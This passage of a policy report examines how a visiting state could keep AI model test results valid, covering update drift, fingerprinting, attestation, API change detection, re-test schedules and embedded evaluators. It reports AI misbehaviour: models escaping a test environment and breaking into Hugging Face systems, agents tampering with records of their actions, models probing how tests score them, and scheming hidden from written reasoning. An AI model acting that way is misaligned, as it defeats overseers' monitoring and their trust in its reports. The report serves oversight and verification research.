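| Code ran exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
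| Code passed after removal of surrounding text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

Chance explains little of this. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June, but only 3% to 7% changed when the researchers gave the survey to the same version twice.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the study had measured a change in behaviour, which many readers mistook for a loss of ability. They argued that a model gets its abilities from its main training run, which takes months and which developers do not repeat. Post-training is cheaper and happens regularly, and it can bring out abilities or suppress them. The coding result in the table supports their argument. The June version of GPT-4 wrapped its code in formatting marks that stopped it from running, but more of the code itself was correct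 than before.

Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the arithmetic test. The first version of the study asked only about prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 numbers that were not prime. The March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime", and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". They thought neither version could do the task.

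Chen and colleagues later revised the study to include 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, which produced the figures above. The June version of GPT-4 called nearly 99% of all the numbers composite, so its 51% accuracy was hardly better than chance. The March version still scored 84%, which seems to contradict the critics, but the difference probably comes from the choice of numbers. The critics excluded any number with a factor below 30, while the revised study drew its composites at random, and most of those have an easily spotted factor such as 2, 3 or 5.

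For a visiting state, the distinction suggests that findings about behaviour, such as how often a model refuses requests or how often jailbreaks work, go out of date faster than findings about ability. This rule was more reliable in 2023 than it is now, because developers have since moved much more practice in mathematics and programming into post-training, so an update can add skills too. A change in behaviour can also distort a test of ability. The June version of GPT-4 no longer wrote out its working when asked, so evaluators who re-ran their old prompts would have reported that it had become worse at arithmetic.

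*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) later found a large change in behaviour behind a single API name. The study held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT models in October 2025, with another AI model playing a user who was losing touch with reality. It compared its API results with those another researcher had obtained in August from the same 14 opening prompts. The ChatGPT-5 model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, and about the reverse in October. GPT-4o scored much the same in both months, which makes it less likely that a difference in method caused the reversal, but 14 conversations per model is a small sample.

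Kirgis and colleagues also found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour in the API version of GPT-4o as on the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI offers that version to represent the one on the website.

Successive models also do not improve steadily. On the tests in *DelusionEval* (2026), the rate of responses linked to delusion rose from 32% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 16% for GPT-5.4. A state that had seen only the earlier results would have predicted GPT-5.4's rate badly.

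### Releases and change notes in 2026

Anthropic's two most capable classes of model, Opus and Mythos, had at least nine releases between 5 February and 9 November 2026. They were Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, the joint release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Opus 5, the 5.1 pair, Opus 5.5 and the 5.2 pair. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* places Opus 5 after Fable 5, and The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) dates the 5.1 pair to 1 September. Releases came every five weeks on average. Evaluators who spent four weeks on each one, the European Union's norm, would have been testing this one company's models almost continuously.

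OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April and made GPT-5.6 generally available in July. GPT-5.6 includes three models, and Willison (2026), a programmer who tries out new models on his blog, ran each at six levels of reasoning, for a total of 18 configurations. Changing the tools or the system instructions would create more.

Developers disclose most when they give a model a new name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a change log. The card for the earlier preview version plots performance against reasoning effort instead of giving a single score, which helps an evaluator see how changing the setting might affect performance. In the same card, OpenAI says it is "continually iterating on our models" and warns that figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in previous cards. A foreign government could learn from this that a model it had examined might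 have changed, but not how.

Developers disclose the least about changes to their serving systems. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it does not usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure, and it published both of its accounts of degraded answers after users had complained. A visiting state with a signed agreement could demand more information than customers get, but it would first have to list the layers of the system it wanted to be told about.

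### How quickly a result goes out of date

A simple calculation shows how small risks add up. The figures are invented. Suppose a developer changes a model once a week, and each update has a 2% chance of altering something that matters to the finding. If the updates are independent, the chance that the finding still holds after six months, or 26 updates, is

0.98^26 ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

If each of n updates has a chance q of mattering, the chance that none of them matters is (1 − q)^n. The next table varies n and q over the same six months.

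| Chance that an update matters | Monthly updates (6) | Fortnightly updates (13) | Weekly updates (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| 2% | 89% | 77% | 59% |
| 5% | 74% | 51% | 26% |
| 10% | 53% | 25% | 6% |

Depending on the row and column, a six-month-old result could be nearly as good as new or almost worthless. Nobody has measured either assumption well. Developers do not generally publish a full count of their changes, and OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o don't include adjustments to instructions, filters and servers. The chance that an update matters is even harder to estimate, because the documented cases are mostly ones that users noticed. Chen and colleagues wanted to show that large shifts can happen on simple tasks, not to measure how common they are. They mention another project, ChatLog, which tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found that most shifts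 were under 5%.

The right value of q also depends on the finding. An update that makes a model more talkative matters to a study of persuasion but hardly affects one of pathogen design. The formula treats each change as permanent, but OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update within days.

Some updates are also riskier than others. Suppose two of the 26 updates are new rounds of post-training, each with a 20% chance of mattering, and the other 24 are small changes, each with a 0.5% chance. The average is still 2%, and the chance that the finding still holds is about 57%, close to the first answer. But most of the risk comes from two updates. If the visiting state heard about both and tested again after each, only the small changes would be left unchecked, and the chance that none of them had mattered would be about 89%.

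## Can a test result be kept valid without resident evaluators?

A visiting state that has tested a model once can try to keep the result valid by checking that the tested version is still the one running, watching from outside for changes, or testing again from time to time. None of these methods requires evaluators to work permanently at the developer, but most need the host's help.

Current commercial practice provides little basis for keeping a test result valid. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their own models in *Silent Updates*. All nine give their models dated or numbered names, and seven publish safety results with figures. But none publishes anything that would let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the safety report. Only two keep a central list of which dated version a general name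 such as "gpt-5" currently refers to. DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind the name several times.

### Proving that the tested model is the one running

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that identifies the file. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single weight produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that produces the same string. The string reveals nothing useful about the weights, so the host can hand it over safely.

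Evaluators record the fingerprint of the model they test. Months later, they compute the fingerprint of the model in use and compare the two. If they match, the weights are identical. A mismatch doesn't show how much the model has changed, because altering one digit, harmlessly compressing the weights and completely retraining the model all produce a new fingerprint.

If the host computes the fingerprint, it can change the model and still send the visiting state the old one. The system instructions, filters and surrounding code can also change while the weights stay the same. Evaluators can fingerprint these too, but developers alter them so often that a match would seldom last.

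A tamper-evident change log allows for legitimate updates. For each change, the host writes an entry that describes it and gives the model's fingerprint before and after. Each entry also contains the fingerprint of the previous entry. If the host later rewrites entry 12, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 13. To hide the change, the host would have to rewrite entry 13 and everything after it, and the visiting state would notice if it had kept a copy of the latest entry's fingerprint.

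Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that such logs could show whether one model descends from another with only a few changes. An agreement could then limit how much a model may change between the test and its release. But the log is only as trustworthy as the hardware and software that produce it. It also covers only what the host enters, so a host can train a second model in secret while keeping a flawless log of the first.

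Attestation ties the fingerprint to a running machine. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. In outline, it works like this:

1. The chip starts in its protected mode and takes a fingerprint of the software as it loads.
2. That software loads the model and takes a fingerprint of the weights.
3. The chip signs both fingerprints with a private key that should never leave it.
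4. The evaluators check the signature against the chip maker's records, and compare the fingerprints with those from the test.

The same protection can keep the weights hidden from the evaluators and the test questions hidden from the host, and it need not slow the model much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small open model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without the protected mode. The protected chip produced about 3% less text per second when handling 64 requests at once, which is closer to commercial use, and 15% less when handling a single request.

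Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that such methods were nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but that existing hardware might not be secure enough for use between states. They expected a working system to take one to four years. At the time, Nvidia's protected mode worked on only one chip at a time, while the largest models run across many. Nvidia had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks, and AI chips had not been through the years of hostile testing needed to justify confidence in them.

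Physical attack matters most here because the chips are in the host's own building. If the host's engineers extracted a chip's private key, they could sign a false statement that the tested model was running. The word "basic" also matters. Two governments can fairly easily approve code that asks a model a fixed set of questions. Agreement is much harder if evaluators want to train the model further or study its internals, because the two sides must then settle in advance what code may run and what information may leave.

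Baker, Kulp and colleagues came to a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They think security features built into chips could give the clearest picture of what the chips are doing, but they also see unsolved technical problems and "severe security challenges", including suppliers that one side does not trust. A Chinese evaluator checking an Nvidia chip, for example, would be relying on an American company's word about the key. States might have to replace insecure chips altogether, or they could attach devices, inspected by both sides, that record the data passing between chips or the power the chips use. These devices could be added to existing chips, but they also need development.

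Attestation also covers only the machines that provide it. A host could attest honestly on one set of chips while running a different model on another. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking the computing a host declares from checking that it has no undeclared computing. The second check requires an inventory of the host's chips, a far larger task than testing one model.

Today's hardware may still be useful for reassurance, even if not for verifying a treaty. A host that wanted to cheat would need to carry out a skilled attack on its own chips, and it would risk being exposed by its staff.

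### Detecting changes from outside

If a model has a public API, a visiting state can monitor it with only an account from the host. Even an unchanged model's answers vary by chance, so evaluators have to compare samples of answers, one collected at the time of the test and one later, using the same prompts and settings. If the model hasn't changed, the two samples should differ only by chance.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) worked out a practical version in *Model Equality Testing*. They gave a model 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages and asked it to continue each one, ten times on average. To compare two samples of these answers, they counted the tokens (words or parts of words) that matched at each position. If answers match better within each sample than between the two, the samples probably came from different models.

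An evaluator can estimate how large a gap chance alone can produce by shuffling the answers between the two samples many times and measuring the gap each time. The test flags the model as changed if the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, so it wrongly flags an unchanged model about 5% of the time.

At that setting, the method detected compressed and watermarked versions of five open models a median of 77.4% of the time across cases. It was much weaker against the mildest compression, which halves the number of digits in each weight. It also detected further training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when those examples were computer code and the test used only encyclopedia text. Evaluators can therefore detect some changes without guessing which subject the developer was working on.

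Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular company, that served Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A closed model has no published weights to compare against, so the reference sample has to come from the host's own service. If that service was already running something other than the tested model when the reference sample was taken, later samples will match it and the error will go unnoticed.

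Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each candidate for the next word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and averages the log probabilities over repeated requests. The values vary even when the model is unchanged, partly because servers process requests in batches of varying size, so this method also needs a statistical comparison. It can detect a single step of further training. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned log probabilities.

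A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), does without them. The method searches for prompts on which the model's two most likely first words are almost tied, and the model still switches between the two at the minimum randomness setting. A tiny change in the weights usually breaks the tie, and one of the words disappears from the answers. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried.

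*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that prompts models to pick at random from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and which ones they favour differs from model to model. The researchers store 5,000 answers as a reference and compare 250 new ones with it at each check.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for settings that affect all the answers alike, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. The scoring requires a copy of the claimed model's weights, which the visiting state does not have, so the host or a neutral laboratory would have to do it.

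The table gives the sample sizes and results. For the two methods from Chauvin and colleagues, the result is the chance that a changed model gets a higher "change score" than an unchanged one, where guessing would give 50%. The results come from different models and kinds of change, so readers can't use them to rank the methods.

| Method | Reference sample | Each later check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
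| Matching text (Gao and colleagues) | 250 answers | 250 answers | 77% of changes caught, with 5% false alarms |
| Log probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues) | 10 one-token answers | 10 one-token answers | 92%, for about $0.14 a year if checked hourly |
| Near-tied prompts (Chauvin and colleagues) | 250 one-token answers | 15 one-token answers | 90%, for about $2.20 a year if checked hourly |
| Random choices (Miao and colleagues) | 5,000 short answers | 250 short answers | Over 99.5% of decisions correct for four models, at under $0.05 a check |
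| Surprising answers (*API-TAIL*) | The model's weights | 200 answers | With 10% of requests diverted, at least 69% caught in 13 of 16 settings; false alarms at most 7% |

Monitoring also gives a rough idea of how often such changes happen. In the log-probability study, researchers checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in total and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Most of the endpoints belonged to companies serving other developers' open models, and the researchers found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints. A dated API version may therefore be considerably more stable than a consumer product whose instructions and tools change every few weeks, although the study flagged only large shifts.

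The researchers asked four of the companies what had happened. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details. The text-only study found eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days, but could match only one directly to a public notice. In that case the provider, Together AI, had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Without a right to ask questions, a visiting state would often detect a change without learning its cause.

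An alarm shows that a model's answers have changed, but not whether the model has become more dangerous. Miao and colleagues could not tell a replaced model from a changed setting. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test meant to ignore harmless adjustments. The test flagged a small change in the randomness setting 8% of the time and a different model 78% of the time, but it also flagged a change in reasoning effort alone 61% of the time. A government would probably want to know about a change in reasoning effort, but it would still have to find out which change had set off the alarm.

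A test that detects no change is also weak evidence that a model is unchanged. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a compressed model with answers from the original. When only 20% came from the compressed model, the text-matching test did no better than chance. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the same test to companies reselling access to well-known models, warns that a pass covers only the questions asked and does not certify faithful service. A better scaffold or a new tool can also make a model more capable without altering its answers to these probes. A state could therefore detect a trivial change in a model's answers within the hour but miss an improvement in its ability to break into networks.

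The host can also make monitoring harder unintentionally. In September 2025 OpenAI began rejecting OpenRouter requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, which makes one-token checks more expensive. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of service of six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside evaluation. An agreement would need to exempt the visiting state's evaluators from those terms.

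Outside monitoring cannot reach a model that the host keeps for internal use. The host could let evaluators query it through a connection limited to a few hundred one-word questions. This would reveal very little about the model's abilities, so a host might accept it more readily than a full test. But the evaluators would need attestation, or someone on site, to know that the connection led to the model the staff were using.

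### When to test again

Outside monitoring cannot measure danger, so a changed model eventually needs another test. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write that an assessment inside a developer can take place when the developer wishes, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced. They prefer to have assessors present continuously, and regard regular reviews with follow-up after important events as a stopgap.

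A fixed schedule lets both sides plan their staff and budgets. It also tells the host exactly when to have a well-behaved version ready. Re-test triggers direct the effort to the riskiest changes, if the evaluators learn of them. Abraham and Bucknall propose combining triggers based on capability, behavioural drift and components. These pose different problems for a foreign government:

- A component trigger can be precise, such as "any further training of the weights". Usually only the host can see that it has happened.
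- A drift trigger can rest on outside monitoring, so the visiting state can observe it directly. It will also respond to many harmless changes.
- A capability trigger, such as a certain score on a set of hacking tasks, comes closest to the real concern. But somebody must already be testing the model regularly to know that it has reached the score.

False alarms limit how useful drift triggers can be. A daily check with a 5% false-alarm rate would go off about 18 times a year even if the model never changed, and running a four-week test after each alarm would take about 72 weeks. If the evaluators set the rate at 0.1%, they would expect one false alarm in almost three years, but they would miss more small changes. They could also respond to an alarm by first asking the host for an explanation, and test only if the answer was unsatisfactory.

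European law shows how hard it is to define which changes to an AI system require a new evaluation. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a formal check against its rules, for systems it classes as high-risk. Usama and Qadir (2026) write in *Where Did the Update Go?* that the Act requires no new assessment for changes that result from a system's continued learning if the initial assessment provided for them. General-purpose models have separate documentation and monitoring requirements, to which the code of practice adds measures on reporting updates. Abraham and Bucknall object that these frameworks often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial" without making clear when a developer must disclose it or evaluate the model again.

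The company that provides the model has the duty to report changes, so it is the first to judge whether its own change was large enough to matter. That can work when a regulator can demand documents and impose fines. A foreign government usually has no such powers over the host, so it would do better with an agreement that lists specific events to report than with one that relies on words like "large". The list could include any further training, any new access to the internet or other software, and any increase in computing time above a stated limit.

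A host might ask for an exemption for small updates whose effects it describes in advance. American regulators already let medical device makers describe future modifications this way. Usama and Qadir examined whether updates to language models stay within such a description. In their method, the developer declares before training which kinds of input the update should affect, and publishes a fingerprint of the declaration so that it cannot be rewritten later. After training, the evaluators run the old and new models on the same inputs. Any decision that changes on an input outside the declared kinds counts as leakage. Nobody has to grade the answers, because the test only checks whether the two models agree.

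Most of the updates had large effects outside their declared area. Usama and Qadir used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields. When they updated a model for one subject or policy with a common low-cost training method, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared area. After medical and legal updates to their two main models, accuracy outside the declared area moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, but 7% to 13% of the decisions there switched between right and wrong. A brief re-test that compared overall scores would therefore have detected almost none of these changes.

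Training the new model to agree with the old one on ordinary questions substantially reduced the leakage. A few hundred to a few thousand questions were then enough to certify that no more than 5% of outside decisions had changed. But in open-ended conversation, no update passed. Even when the model was unchanged, processing the requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of its replies. A 5% allowance would also be far too loose for a state worried about rare sabotage. On this evidence, a host's assurance that an update is narrow is a poor reason to skip a test, even if the host believes it.

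### Choosing versions at random

Random selection needs neither a definition of an important change nor an alarm. Arms treaties have long used small quotas of inspections in a similar way. Suppose the host puts 26 versions into use in a year and the evaluators can test five, which they draw by lot. If one version is dangerous, the chance that they draw it is

5 / 26 ≈ 0.19, or 19%.

If three versions are dangerous, the evaluators miss them all only when all five draws come from the 23 safe ones. There are 33,649 ways to choose five versions from 23, and 65,780 ways to choose five from 26. The chance of drawing at least one dangerous version is therefore

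1 − 33,649 / 65,780 ≈ 0.49, or 49%.

To catch a single dangerous version nine times in ten, the evaluators would have to test 24 of the 26.

A fault that persists across versions is easier to catch. The table compares random selection with a fixed schedule that tests every fifth version. For the fixed schedule, we assume the host knows which versions will be tested and places the fault between tests whenever it can.

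| Successive versions with the fault | Every fifth version | Five drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 19% |
| 3 | 0% | 49% |
| 4 | 0% | 60% |
| 5 | 100% | 69% |
| 10 | 100% | 93% |

A fixed schedule is better at finding long-lasting faults that nobody is trying to hide, such as an unintended side effect of training, while random selection is better against a host that would use a dangerous version briefly and then withdraw it. Drawing one version at random from each successive group of five combines the two methods. A fault in a single version then has a 20% chance of being found, and one that lasts for nine versions is certain to be found because it must fill at least one whole group.

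These figures hold only if a test always reveals the fault. If it does so only six times in ten, the chance of catching one bad version falls from 19% to 12%, and the chance of catching at least one of three falls from 49% to 31%.

Fingerprints make random selection more practical. The host records the fingerprint of each version when it enters use and stores the file. At the end of the year, the two sides draw five version numbers by a method that neither controls, and the host must produce files that match the recorded fingerprints. The evaluators can then do all their testing in one visit, and the host cannot prepare a special version after learning which ones were drawn. The disadvantage is that a dangerous version from January might not come to light until December, long after the host had stopped using it.

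The parties must also agree on what counts as a version. If they count only changes to the weights, a new tool or a looser filter can create a dangerous system without adding to the list. If they count every change to the instructions and software, the list might grow from 26 to 100, and testing five versions would catch a single bad one 5% of the time. Either way, the evaluators draw from a list the host wrote, so they have no chance of finding a version the host left off.

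## How does standing access work, and what has it found?

Evaluators who work among the host's staff may hear about a version the host left off its list. They can also learn of a change before it happens and see whether the host fixes the problems they report. A few organisations began working this way inside American AI companies in 2026, at first for days or weeks at a time.

### One update, from notice to report

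Suppose a host plans another round of post-training to make its model better at long programming tasks. Its agreement with the visiting state requires it to announce every such round. In the notice, the host names the starting checkpoint, describes the training tasks, lists any new tools, and gives the date when its own staff will start using the updated model. The evaluators then work out which of their earlier findings the update could overturn. A model that programs better may well hack better too, so they start with cyber tests and tests of whether the model stays within its permissions. They can probably recheck their findings on pathogen design later.

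During training, the host shares checkpoints from several stages, which can reveal behaviour that the finished model no longer shows. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. Signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal while appearing to follow instructions, can also increase during training and then disappear from the written reasoning. Sharing the extra checkpoints requires fairly little from the host, because evaluators can reach them while training continues, through the same kind of connection they would use for a released model.

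Next, the evaluators compare the new version with the old one on the same tasks, with the same settings. Suppose the old model took an unauthorised action in 3% of runs and the new one does so in 6%. If the evaluators start afresh, the number of independent runs they need of each version is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The 7.85 comes from asking for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With these figures,

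n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0564) / 0.0009 ≈ 750.

If the evaluators already know the old rate precisely from many earlier runs, they need about 320 runs of the new version and none of the old, by a similar calculation. A team with standing access builds up such a baseline as it works. The saving disappears if the host has changed the model's tools or instructions since those runs. Evaluators can check for this by repeating a sample of the old tasks on the old checkpoint in the new set-up.

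If the rate has risen, the evaluators ask the staff why. An engineer may know that a broken tool caused half of the failures, or training records may show that some practice tasks rewarded the model for ignoring its limits. The host then proposes a fix. The evaluators repeat the tests on the fixed version and add new ones, because the fix may work only on the cases that failed.

Finally, the evaluators tell the visiting state what they tested, what had changed, what information the host refused them, and which earlier findings still hold. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the developer to reply with a plan to act on its recommendations. A visiting state would probably also want a short note after each update, because a company may release two or three models in a quarter. For many small updates, the note could be one line reporting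 that the evaluators found no change.

### Remote access and work on site

Evaluators could do much of this over a network connection. Charnock and colleagues divide the information evaluators need into three categories, and the table applies these to both forms of standing access.

| Source of information | Remote standing access | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Models and infrastructure | Successive checkpoints, and copies of some internal systems | The live systems that run, monitor and restrict the models |
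| Staff | Questionnaires and scheduled interviews | Also meetings, demonstrations, internal messages and casual conversation, if the host allows them |
| Documents | Records that the host is willing to send out | More sensitive records, which evaluators read on the host's devices |

In principle, a remote evaluator could have the same access as an employee who works from home. But Charnock and colleagues expect hosts to show more to people on site, because hosts can supervise them and control what leaves the building. A host that copies its internal systems for remote evaluators also has to keep the copies up to date, and the evaluators can't easily check that the copies match the originals. Evaluators on site can compare what managers tell them with what they see, but their presence may make staff more guarded.

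METR's review of four developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is the nearest thing so far to remote standing access. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and supplied a wide range of unpublished information. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. It designed the review to be repeated periodically, regardless of release dates, so it can cover models that the public never sees. But METR depends on each company to identify its most capable model. It also found that the companies differ in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing power. Even an honest company with loose records might be unable to show that it had no undeclared project.

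Evaluators can also gain experience from repeated tests without having any right to return. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists at least nine assessments of OpenAI models that METR made in partnership with the company between March 2023 and June 2026. METR could compare each new model with several predecessors, but OpenAI could have declined the next assessment at any time.

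The case for going on site grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI models in an internal test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that this happened much earlier in development than the usual pre-release test, so such a test could not have caught it. Remote access to earlier checkpoints would solve the timing problem. But Apollo also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Evaluators can't learn about these procedures by querying a model, however early they receive it.

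A foreign state that mainly wants to know what declared models can do might settle for remote access to each checkpoint. If it wants to know whether the host's controls work, or whether the host has undeclared models, it has much more reason to ask to send people on site.

### The case for continuous access

An embedded assessment can run for a fixed period, until the evaluators finish, or indefinitely. A fixed period is the easiest to plan for, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the parties have to choose its length before the evaluators understand the systems, and that a deadline may discourage the evaluators from following up something unexpected.

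A flexible assessment ends when the evaluators have met agreed conditions, such as completing a list of tests or answering each question to a stated level of confidence. This suits difficult investigations better. But the parties may disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient, so an agreement could also set a maximum length for the assessment.

Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous access mainly because a developer's internal systems change so often that even a thorough review soon goes out of date. Evaluators with continuous access can notice a change as it happens and investigate an incident without negotiating a new contract. They don't have to relearn the systems on each visit, and they can check months later that a fix still works.

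But continuous access takes up staff at both organisations all year, and few organisations are qualified to do the work. Evaluators may also grow too close to the people they assess, so Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who stay outside the company should check the findings from time to time. They accept that periodic reviews may give assurance comparable to continuous access where systems change slowly, but expect such cases to be uncommon.

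They argue from the pace of change and from practice in other industries, because no AI company had yet hosted evaluators continuously when they wrote. Their argument is probably right for findings about monitoring or permissions, which a developer can change in an afternoon. Continuous presence adds much less when the finding is that a model can already do something dangerous.

### What evaluators found on site

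In March 2026 one METR evaluator spent three weeks on site at Anthropic, testing part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. The evaluator found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. The monitoring missed some activity altogether, and sometimes failed to recognise harmful behaviour. METR said that one flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that on-site access helped.

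One person working for three weeks could examine only part of the monitoring. METR doesn't report testing whether warnings reached a suitable reviewer in time to prevent harm. METR and Anthropic only tentatively planned a follow-up, so we can learn more from the exercise about how evaluators find weaknesses than about how they confirm repairs.

The second case was the investigation of the Hugging Face incident in July and August, which METR conducted with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control potentially untrustworthy AI systems. They planned two days on site at OpenAI but spent six, because the company agreed to further visits to clear up questions and address limitations in earlier drafts of the report. The evaluators asked how OpenAI had assembled the data it gave them and requested a fuller set of transcripts.

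They reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. That was too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 of computing credit. They concluded that one of the main motives of the models being studied had been to find out how the test would score their work. They also estimated that about 10% of the activity of the agents being studied was missing from the transcripts, and found that those agents had tampered with the record of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

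Those last two figures should matter to a visiting state because embedded evaluators still learn most of what they know from records on the host's systems, and those records can be incomplete or false even if no employee has lied. METR and Redwood could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, so they had few ways to fill the gaps.

The third set of findings comes from a longer stay at Anthropic, which in October gave a METR team access similar to its employees'. METR's first report from that access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published on 5 November and examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret the evidence, much of which had several plausible readings. Anthropic used its right to redact the report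 to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so a foreign government reading it would have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

The report nevertheless drew attention to Anthropic's use of AI in developing its models, which outsiders had found hard to judge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the report showed that this use speeds up development significantly. The report prompted concern about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without human help. A rival state would want to know this at least as much as what the current model can do.

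### What the companies promised in September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September.

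More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, soon set out what they thought such promises should mean. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for access equal to that of a company's highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. It also calls for evaluators to control what their reports conclude, be able to speak directly to the company's board, and be protected against lawsuits or loss of funding if their findings are unflattering.

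The companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to less. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could meet a pledge worded that way with a short test by an outside firm.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees are working in the company's offices. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, and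 it cannot veto publication. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. The published terms are close to what Amodei promised, though by early December the METR team had been in place for less than two months.

### OpenAI's four agreements and their critics

OpenAI took longer and offered less. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published a document on 22 September saying outside access should let assessors "challenge our assumptions". In it, OpenAI invited assessors to examine its safety cases from training through to public release. A safety case is a structured argument that an activity's risks are adequately controlled. OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November.

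Apollo Research has the largest team whose size is public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to undermine the methods that developers use to align and control them or their successors, asking:

- whether training rewards such attempts
- whether demanding tests can provoke them
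- whether they have happened during internal use
- whether the model's reasoning would give them away.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected checkpoints, training data, test results, records of flagged behaviour and conversations with researchers.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. In this form of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work resembles a technical service more than an independent check.

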